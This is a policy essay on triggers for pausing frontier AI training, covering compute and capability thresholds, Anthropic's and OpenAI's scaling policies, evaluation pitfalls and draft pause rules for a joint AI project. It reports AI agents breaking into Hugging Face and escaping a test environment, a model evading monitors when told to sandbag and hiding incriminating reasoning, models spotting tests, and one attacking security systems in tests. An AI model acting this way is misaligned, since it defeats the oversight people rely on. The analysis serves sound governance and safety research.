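The alert level has the same purpose as the margin between a reactor's set point and its safety limit. Anthropic's 2023 policy expressed this margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company would test after every fourfold increase and design its tests to give warning at least sixfold below the dangerous level. A model just under the alert level at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power.

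Companies write the early steps more carefully than the last one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted twelve companies that had published or updated such policies in 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or named a capability at which they would pause development. California, New York and the EU now require large developers to publish such policies but let the companies decide most of the content.

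### Counting computation instead

Governments could also base triggers on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶.

Such a threshold is easy to check. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity, takes about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The managers know this before the run starts, and an inspector could estimate it from the number of chips, the electricity use and the dates.

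The computing power used to train a model is a weaker sign of danger than the model's abilities. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about an eighth as many, well under a limit meant to cover it. Developers also improve models after the main training run by giving them tools or more time to work on a problem. The total number of operations also doesn't show which abilities a model has acquired.

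| | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| When is the result known? | Before the run starts | After testing, which may be late in the run |
| What does an outsider need to check it? | Records of chips, power and time | The model itself, skilled testers and good tests |
| How closely does it track danger? | Loosely, and less so each year | More closely, if the tests are sound |
| How can a developer stay below it? | Train more efficiently or hide part of the run | Test badly or interpret the results generously |

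Heim and Koessler recommended in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that governments use compute to decide which models need a closer look, and choose precautions based on other evidence. This approach suits a pre-agreed trigger well because crossing the compute threshold can require a test, and governments can then debate what the result should require.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would therefore have to pause if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching protections were ready.

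The commitment always had an escape clause in a footnote. Under the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, much broader version, Anthropic might lower its protections if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. This is close to the escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty, since Anthropic would have judged for itself whether a rival had triggered the exception.

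Part of the policy did take effect in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold concerned whether a model could help people with modest resources and expertise with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could not establish that the model had crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out, so it activated the ASL-3 protections, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A developer that follows this approach treats a model as over the threshold until tests show otherwise, so weak evidence leads to more caution.

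Anthropic could act while still uncertain because the response was ASL-3, which Anthropic (2026) reported had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. A pause would have been much more demanding, and version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the language that implied one.

Anthropic gave several reasons. One was that if it stopped and its rivals did not, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought that one company might not be able to build some of the protections it had planned for later levels. It cited the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

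Anthropic had also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. For example, in a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, but the models dated from mid-2025.

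The last reason is that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could oblige the company to pay for very costly protections or to pause. The European Commission had a similar incentive not to recommend fines against Spain and Portugal.

Some of these reasons are weaker against a trigger agreed between governments. A joint AI project would end competition among its members, though not with outsiders, and could call on their security agencies. Ambiguity and the incentive to avoid a finding would remain and probably get worse, because twenty governments can disagree about a test in more ways than one company can.

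Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research center GovAI, are among the critics who say Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding when it was conditional. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it would have required a sacrifice. Describing the risk as unacceptable in a report that also justifies the release, they say, won't have the same effect. They warn that other companies may now weaken their own promises, and they think Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if the real problem is that nobody can stop alone.

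Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive about the new version of Anthropic's policy the longer they studied it. They had never thought the company likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised a Risk Report every three to six months that also covers some models it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund say the company will be "grading its own homework", because it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

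Their argument for honesty is persuasive within its limits, but even an unused commitment can change how managers plan. Anthropic removed this one before it came due, so nobody can now find out how much it changed their planning.

Version 3.0 also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. The old policy had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of progress. The new policy kept only the higher one and defined it as a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The company has since changed the policy again, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A government would be reluctant to tie an automatic stop to a definition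 that the developer can rewrite twice in six months, though frequent revision is sensible when the science is this young.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has gone through the whole sequence, from suspicion to finding to release, with GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, after which it pauses some frontier training for two weeks |
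| August 6 | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra |
| August 7 | It announces this and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet new security controls |
| August 28 | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | It announces that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold |
| September 3 | It releases Astra |
| November 17 | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates "Critical" |
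| December 1 | The UK AI Security Institute publishes test results that support both ratings |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The halt would not have been fully automatic, because OpenAI itself would decide what was adequate. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, the company paused only the work that did not yet meet its new controls, which included encrypting the model's weights and monitoring its reasoning for risky actions. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, almost four weeks before it was sure. Anthropic had also acted on that basis in 2025.

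OpenAI released the model two days after confirming the rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026) defends this by pointing to the protections added in the meantime. In one set of attempts to trick the models into prohibited hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the rest. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking uses to a small group of testers at first. The highest rating in the framework did not keep the model off the market, and it is hard to judge from outside whether these measures were enough.

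The longest interruptions instead followed incidents, which are easier to recognize than capabilities and harder for managers to explain away. OpenAI paused frontier training after its agents broke into another company, and it held back the larger run until it met new safety requirements for the training environment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

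An outside body eventually checked OpenAI's finding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. Its earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, and this one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

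| Model | Networks compromised | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was somewhat easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) cautions that the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Switching off the safeguards is the right choice for a trigger, because a thief who steals the weights can remove them, and the members of a joint AI project would want to know what the model can do before anyone decides how to restrain it.

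Another evaluator was less sure about the top level. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's own experts had watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. The evaluators probably meant different things by "hardened". Terms like "hardened", "many" and "critical systems" leave room for honest experts to reach opposite findings, and a government that wanted to avoid a stop would easily find an expert to support it.

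AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, in the week before its release, so an outside evaluator that already has a test and access to the model can produce a result within days. A hold of a few weeks would leave time to run a test and repeat it.

### How the tests go wrong

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by giving it suitable tools, instructions, time and money. If testers do this badly, they record failures on tasks the model can do. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy cost $429 or more, so a tester who had stopped each run at $400 would have seen it fail more often than it succeeded. Results are also uncertain when testers make only a few attempts. Ten failures in a row are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26 percent, which would be enough for a criminal.

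Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at this.

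Recognizing a test matters most if a model then behaves differently. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores below its real ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to sandbag and avoid detection, it could evade the company's monitors. Astra also controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and includes less incriminating information in it. These findings are not evidence that Astra sandbagged on its own initiative, and its high hacking scores suggest that it didn't. But a trigger based on test scores is least reliable for models that can hide their abilities, which are the models its drafters should fear most.

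Models' ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem when testing their tendencies than when testing their capabilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have learned what such tests look like. Cotra doubts that outsiders can tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

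A test is saturated when models pass it so easily that its scores no longer distinguish between them. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed ones. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Sol and Astra differed only modestly on Irregular's individual tasks. They scored 94 and 100 percent at simulated network attacks, 85 and 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, and almost the same at evading detection. On AISI's harder test, they scored zero and 100 percent.

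AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. A jump from no successes to all successes leaves no room for an alert level in between. Part of the jump may come from the way the test is scored. If an attack takes 20 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes the attack about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it completes 36 percent of attacks, and at 99 percent it completes 82 percent. Steady improvement on each step can thus look like a sudden jump in completed attacks. Testers can get earlier warning by basing the alert level on the number of steps a model completes, although this won't help if a new training method improves all the steps at once.

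A correct finding does little good if the safeguards then fail, as the breakers at Salem did. The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier.

### Can outsiders check a company's finding?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's findings. Its experience is the best available evidence on whether an independent body could make a finding that governments would accept.

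In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August report covered models up to July 15 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed for METR, as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

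If models are safe mostly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, that assurance won't last as they improve. This is a good argument for having capability thresholds. It also means a company can't satisfy a threshold's requirements just by repeating last year's safety case.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next review, which covered automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the developer and a well-informed outside reviewer could have much the same evidence and still not settle whether a trigger had fired.

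Although the research threshold looks numerical, applying it requires an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without the AI, which can't be measured directly. On the day METR published its review, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. February's version of the threshold also used a doubling of speed, but compared with the pace of 2018 to 2024, not the previous year's. It was also limited to the speedup a model could cause, while a company may also speed up because it has bought more chips or hired more people.

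Secrecy also makes capability thresholds harder to use as triggers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted because it might help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government asked to stop a profitable run based on such a finding would have to trust the reviewer, since it could not check the reasoning.

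### Which thresholds could carry an automatic consequence today?

Nobody has tried to attach an automatic stop to any of these conditions in an agreement between governments, so the right-hand column below is inference from how the conditions have performed so far.

| Condition | How clear is the finding? | What could follow automatically |
|---|---|---|
| A run reaches a set amount of training compute | Very clear | Tests by an outside body |
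| The developer misses a required test | Very clear | A hold until the test is complete |
| A model breaks into a named test network unaided | Clear, while the test lasts | Tighter security, no release, and a short hold |
| Tests cannot rule out serious help with biological weapons | Fairly clear, but soon true of every new model | Filters and tighter security, without a stop |
| A model would double the pace of AI research | Disputed even among insiders | A review by the council |
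| A model is likely to resist human control | No settled method | Nothing based on a score |

A missed test deadline is the most promising trigger for a stop. As with unpaid UN dues, anyone can see whether the condition is met, and the developer can end the hold without anyone's permission. It also discourages concealment, because a developer that withholds a model from testers halts its own training run. But a developer could meet the deadline with a poor test, so an outside body would have to conduct the test.

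A result from the test network could justify a short hold because it leaves little room for dispute. A false alarm is possible, as Irregular's doubts about fully hardened targets suggest, but it would cause only a short delay. The same result would be a poor basis for a long stop. OpenAI has argued that its safeguards made a "Critical" model fit for release, and governments would want to examine that argument before giving up the model for months.

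The biological threshold has the opposite problem. "Cannot rule out" was a useful condition in 2025, when it separated Claude Opus 4 from earlier models. Models now pass most of the quick tests, so each new one would meet the condition and an automatic pause would be permanent.

For loss of control, an observed event may work better as a trigger than a capability score. Investigators can establish from the logs whether agents have left an isolated test environment, as OpenAI's did in July. A hold could begin as soon as anyone confirmed the escape, well before anyone knew its cause. This trigger would come late, since some harm might already have occurred, but an escape contained by a second barrier could set it off without anyone being harmed.

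Any test named in an agreement will also become too easy to measure further gains in capability. Both Astra models solve Zero Energy in every completed run, so it can show that a later model has reached their level, but not how far it exceeds it. AISI needed five months to build the test, twice as long as OpenAI took to replace GPT-6 Astra. Governments that rely on such tests would have to start building the next one before any model has passed the current one.

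## Could a joint AI project pause without a council vote?

No joint AI project exists, but researchers have drafted rules for several possible projects and treaties. Under some of these drafts, a training run would stop before any council met. The drafts differ most in what happens when the people in charge cannot agree.

Two of the papers describe projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over AGI development, so the project's board answers to only one country. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project that nine democracies would found together. That project is modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which governments began jointly running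 communications satellites in the 1960s.

Two other drafts are treaties that would limit AI development everywhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate all training above a compute threshold. It would allow no exemption for an international laboratory, so it would bind a joint AI project too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs, possibly for decades.

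The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a smaller step, in which the United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once AI progress crossed a threshold. It would use the month to host a convention on how to govern what comes next. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

### What would set off a pause

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run, much as stop-work rules do on an oil rig. The employee contacts a duty officer, and the request goes through no one else before the run stops. Senior staff rotate through this job and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The employee then has about an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board within several more hours. Longer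 pauses need approval from more senior people.

This advance authorization also lets a saboteur stop the project for an hour, which Hastings-Woodhouse accepts because a pause that had to be reviewed first might come too late. The President could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis that the technical staff knew nothing about.

She also wants fixed capability thresholds, but thinks the project would first have to develop tests for them. One test would check whether a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon from start to finish. If it became clear that nobody could develop good enough tests in time, she would treat that as a reason to pause.

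The treaty drafts base their limits on compute. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². A cluster of 100,000 chips like the one in the previous section would reach the higher limit in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests cannot find a kind of failure nobody has thought of. They would instead use tests to update the compute threshold, changing it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before.

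Scholefield and colleagues combine the two approaches. Once a model crossed a compute threshold, government safety institutes would examine it at intervals during training. The developer would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable. If the institutes found that it wasn't, the governments would have to make sure that development paused.

MacAskill's threshold would mark the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. A panel of experts would decide whether the threshold had been reached, using benchmarks and economic figures as guidelines.

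### What happens in a deadlock

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, a divided board would probably leave the run stopped. The technical teams must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe, and she suggests requiring a supermajority to resume. Her board is partly modeled on a US nuclear safety board with up to five members. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would let two members with doubts keep a run stopped. She expects runs to stay stopped because she thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI models much more advanced than those of 2025.

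Forethought's proposed project would rarely be deadlocked over a pause, because the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could pause or resume a training run alone. The major decisions that need a two-thirds majority include deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not pausing or resuming a run.

Members could write a trigger into the project's scaling policy, which also needs a two-thirds vote. But enforcing the project's agreements counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any vote to enforce the trigger against itself.

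The proposal's main text requires a major decision to have the support of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the vote, but the attached draft treaty omits the founding-member requirement. Companies may buy up to 23 percent of the shares but may not vote. If they bought the full 23 percent and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 67.5 percent of the vote, just over two-thirds. Under the draft treaty, the other founders could then not block any major decision it supported.

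Forethought's proposal would give member governments access to kill switches in the data centers in case the United States tries to take over the project. It doesn't specify whether one government may use a switch alone, or who may turn the computers back on. If each government may act alone, any of the nine could stop the project, even though the voting rules give that decision to one country.

MIRI's draft has the most detailed rules, and the effect of a deadlock depends on what is being decided. A council of two members, the United States and China, governs the coalition at first, and both must agree to any new decision. If they disagree, the existing ban stays in place. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body can tighten the compute limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A run between the two compute limits can't start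 until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing.

Once the run has started, disagreement favors whoever wants to continue. The technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying behavior, but each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this veto rule would let China or the United States cancel a pause of its own run. The other country might also be able to veto a restart, since the technical body decides that too.

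The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend contains no rule for deadlock, so if two safety institutes disagreed about a joint project's model, the treaty wouldn't determine which finding counted or when a pause ended. Some institutes may be able to examine only models developed in their own country, so the others would have to accept their results.

| Proposal | Condition | Who makes the finding | Consequence | Restart | Deadlock |
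|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | An imminent danger or a crossed threshold | Any technical employee at first, then the board | Immediate halt | Safety case, perhaps with a supermajority | Probably stays stopped |
| Forethought | Left to a later policy | Left to a later policy | Left to a later policy | Apparently an ordinary majority | The United States decides |
| MacAskill's convention | Signs of an intelligence explosion | A panel of experts | One-month American pause | After a month, unless extended | Probably resumes |
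| Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risk above a compute threshold | Safety institutes | Governments pause development | No rule | No rule |
| Scher and colleagues | Too much compute, or worrying behavior | The technical body | A ban, or a pause of the run | When the technical body thinks it safe | The ban stays, but one member can cancel a pause |

### The call to slow down

The most prominent proposal of late 2026 would slow AI development without stopping it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group of agents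 could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

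Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his plan contains no trigger for a stop. But evaluators already working inside a laboratory could make a finding sooner than a team that still had to negotiate access.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that its terms amount to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development, and links to a discussion of an open letter by employees of frontier laboratories.

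By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

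A speed limit, like a trigger, needs a measurement and a consequence. If work must stop when the limit is exceeded and can't resume until safety catches up, the limit is a form of pause. The members of a joint AI project would still have to agree on how to measure speed, which METR and Anthropic found hard to settle even with access to the same laboratory.

### When may work resume?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should end limits on AI, a question that most proposals give less attention than the limits themselves. He imagines that NATO's members and China have capped training compute and will raise the cap in steps. He examined the exit terms of earlier arms control and environmental treaties, which mostly cover what happens when a government wants to leave. He found none that named a specific achievement after which the whole treaty would end.

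Finke judges possible conditions by accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in descending order of weight. An accurate condition is met only when the risk has actually fallen, even though companies will be trying hard to meet it and others may be trying to stop them. The second criterion is how much sovereignty the condition leaves to governments. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met, and a condition has precedent if it has worked in earlier treaties.

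| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits stay unless everyone agrees | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
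| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

None of the conditions rates highly on both accuracy and sovereignty. An absence of incidents is easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one. Founding a joint AI project would let governments spend more on safety, but they would still have to decide when the project itself could go further.

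Progress in safety is the most accurate condition in Finke's table, but it is hard to test. He describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers tried for 3,000 hours to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A project that had restarted on the evidence of the first test would have relied on safeguards that people could break in less than a week.

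Finke recommends that the limits last five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members can't agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. Any member could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one.

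The two-year extension requires agreement, so a deadlock in the fifth year would end the limits whether or not the risk had fallen. Governments might not sign without that expiry. The opposite default seems better for a single run that has already crossed a capability threshold. The run would stay stopped until the evidence was available, because the members already have a specific reason to think the model is dangerous.

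### One design, hour by hour

The following design is an illustration with invented numbers. Ten states own equal shares of a joint AI project and have one vote each. A qualified majority is seven votes. The project is training a model on 100,000 chips, which cost $4.8 million a day.

Before the run, the members agree on three conditions for an automatic hold:

- The model breaks into a named test network unaided.
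- AI agents leave an isolated test environment.
- The project misses a required test.

A panel of seven specialists makes the findings, and each finding requires four votes. If the council leaves a seat on the panel empty for 60 days, an outside official named in the treaty fills it. This prevents a government from disabling the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

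| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The model breaks into the test network. An alert goes to the duty officer, the panel and all ten governments. |
| Hour 1 | The duty officer saves the model and stops the run. If the officer does nothing, the run stops anyway. |
| Hours 1 to 6 | The panel's engineers look for errors in the test. |
| Hours 6 to 60 | Eight fresh copies of the model attack a corrected network. |
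| Hour 66 | The panel publishes its finding. |
| Hour 72 | If the panel has found a false alarm, the hold lapses. If it has confirmed the result, a 30-day pause begins. |
| Day 8 | The council's time to reject the pause runs out. |
| Day 33 | The pause renews for 30 days unless the panel has approved a restart or seven members vote to end it. |

The alert should reach everyone at once, so that no government learns about it from another. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American precedent, a system for urgent intelligence reports that began in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time for a report to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

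Seventy-two hours is barely enough to repeat the test. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to compromise the UK's hardest test network, so the testers have to run several copies of the model at the same time. If the model succeeds in half of its attempts, there is a 1 in 16 chance that four copies all fail and a 1 in 256 chance that eight do. At Astra's median of $429 per attempt, eight attempts cost about $3,400, which is trivial compared with the cost of the idle chips.

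During the hold, nobody except the panel's testers may train the model, use it for other work or copy its weights. If the panel can't reach four votes either way, the hold lasts another seven days. If the panel is still divided after that, the 30-day pause begins and the council can reject it.

The finding triggers the longer pause automatically, so nobody has to recommend it. The rule works this way because of the European Commission's reluctance to recommend fines. The pause continues unless seven governments vote to end it, so four worried governments can keep it in place.

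The project can restart training only after meeting three conditions that the members wrote down before the run. It must explain how the model broke in. Outside testers must have failed to defeat its new safeguards for a fixed number of days, including in an open challenge. It must also have protected the weights to a stated security standard. Once four panelists find that the project has met all three conditions, training resumes after 48 hours unless seven governments object. The panel can also approve training only up to the next test, much as Finke would raise his compute cap in steps.

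By Finke's criteria, this restart rule is fairly easy to verify but only moderately accurate. Testers can establish that nobody broke the safeguards in 30 days, but not that nobody will break them later.

### Four problems for the design

Suppose the alarm is false, and the model got in only because someone had left a password in the test network's files. The engineers find the password within six hours, all eight copies fail against the corrected network, and the run resumes at hour 72. The chips have been idle for about three days, which costs $14.4 million, or $1.44 million per member. A mistaken 30-day pause would cost another $144 million. Seven governments could end it early, but they would have to overrule their own experts in public, so they might let it run the full 30 days.

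The government hosting the data centers may refuse to pause and order the operators to carry on. Forethought proposes putting half of the data centers outside the United States and giving every founding member access to the kill switches. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants to cut the data centers off from outside networks to protect the model weights, and she points out that this rules out a remote switch. The members would have to choose between better security against theft and the ability to shut down the data centers without the host's cooperation.

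The member governments could station staff from several countries at the site, as MIRI's draft provides for inspectors. They could also require the chips to have a new authorization every few days, which those staff would bring in by hand, so the run would stop if the host expelled them. Neither measure would stop a determined host for long, since its engineers would control the building and could look for a way around the authorization. The other governments could still shut down their half of the computers and withhold money, staff and new chips. With half the chips, a month's remaining training would take about two months, which would give those governments some time to bargain.

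The agreed trigger would at least make the refusal obvious, because the host could no longer say that the council hadn't decided yet. The host would be breaking a promise, and possibly its own law if its parliament had written the hold into a statute.

A pause could let a rival outside the project catch up. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A 72-hour hold would use up a little over 1 percent of that lead, and a 30-day pause about 14 percent. If the lead shrank to one month, a 30-day pause would use up all of it. MacAskill's one-month pause has the same limit, and he assumes the leader is significantly more than a month ahead.

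A clause that ends the pause if a rival comes close to catching up would require the members to judge a secret program, as Britain and the United States did when they invoked the escalator clause against Japan in 1938. Any member that disliked the pause could produce alarming intelligence to trigger the clause. It is also unnecessary, because the design already lets seven governments end a pause for any reason. The members should also agree that no government that leaves the project during a pause can take a copy of the weights. They could tell the rival about the pause over a hotline like the one planned between Washington and Beijing, though the rival might respond by speeding up.

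The project's managers gain nothing by delaying a test, because a missed test automatically triggers a hold, whatever the excuse, and the panel conducts the tests itself. The managers could still train the model to do badly on the tests, or the model might do so on its own. Embedded evaluators could watch the training, which would make it harder for the managers to cheat this way.

A government could also move its most dangerous work to a national laboratory, which the trigger doesn't cover. Under Forethought's proposal, members would need the project's approval only for outside training runs above 10²⁷ operations. That limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and the same 100,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach it, so a member could do a great deal without approval. For its pauses to matter, a joint AI project would need a much lower limit on outside training and inspectors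 to check compliance.

This last problem is the hardest to fix with better drafting. The project's design can make testing unavoidable for work done inside it, but each strict rule gives members another reason to work outside it.

### The case for leaving every pause to governments

Many people would object to this approach because a pause on frontier AI could affect a country's security, its economy and the treatment of diseases, and voters can't remove a panel of specialists. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, which requires value judgments. She argues that her proposed board should judge only technical safety and leave matters such as negotiations with adversaries to the government. But she admits that the line is blurred, because fear of a rival can affect how much risk a board thinks acceptable.

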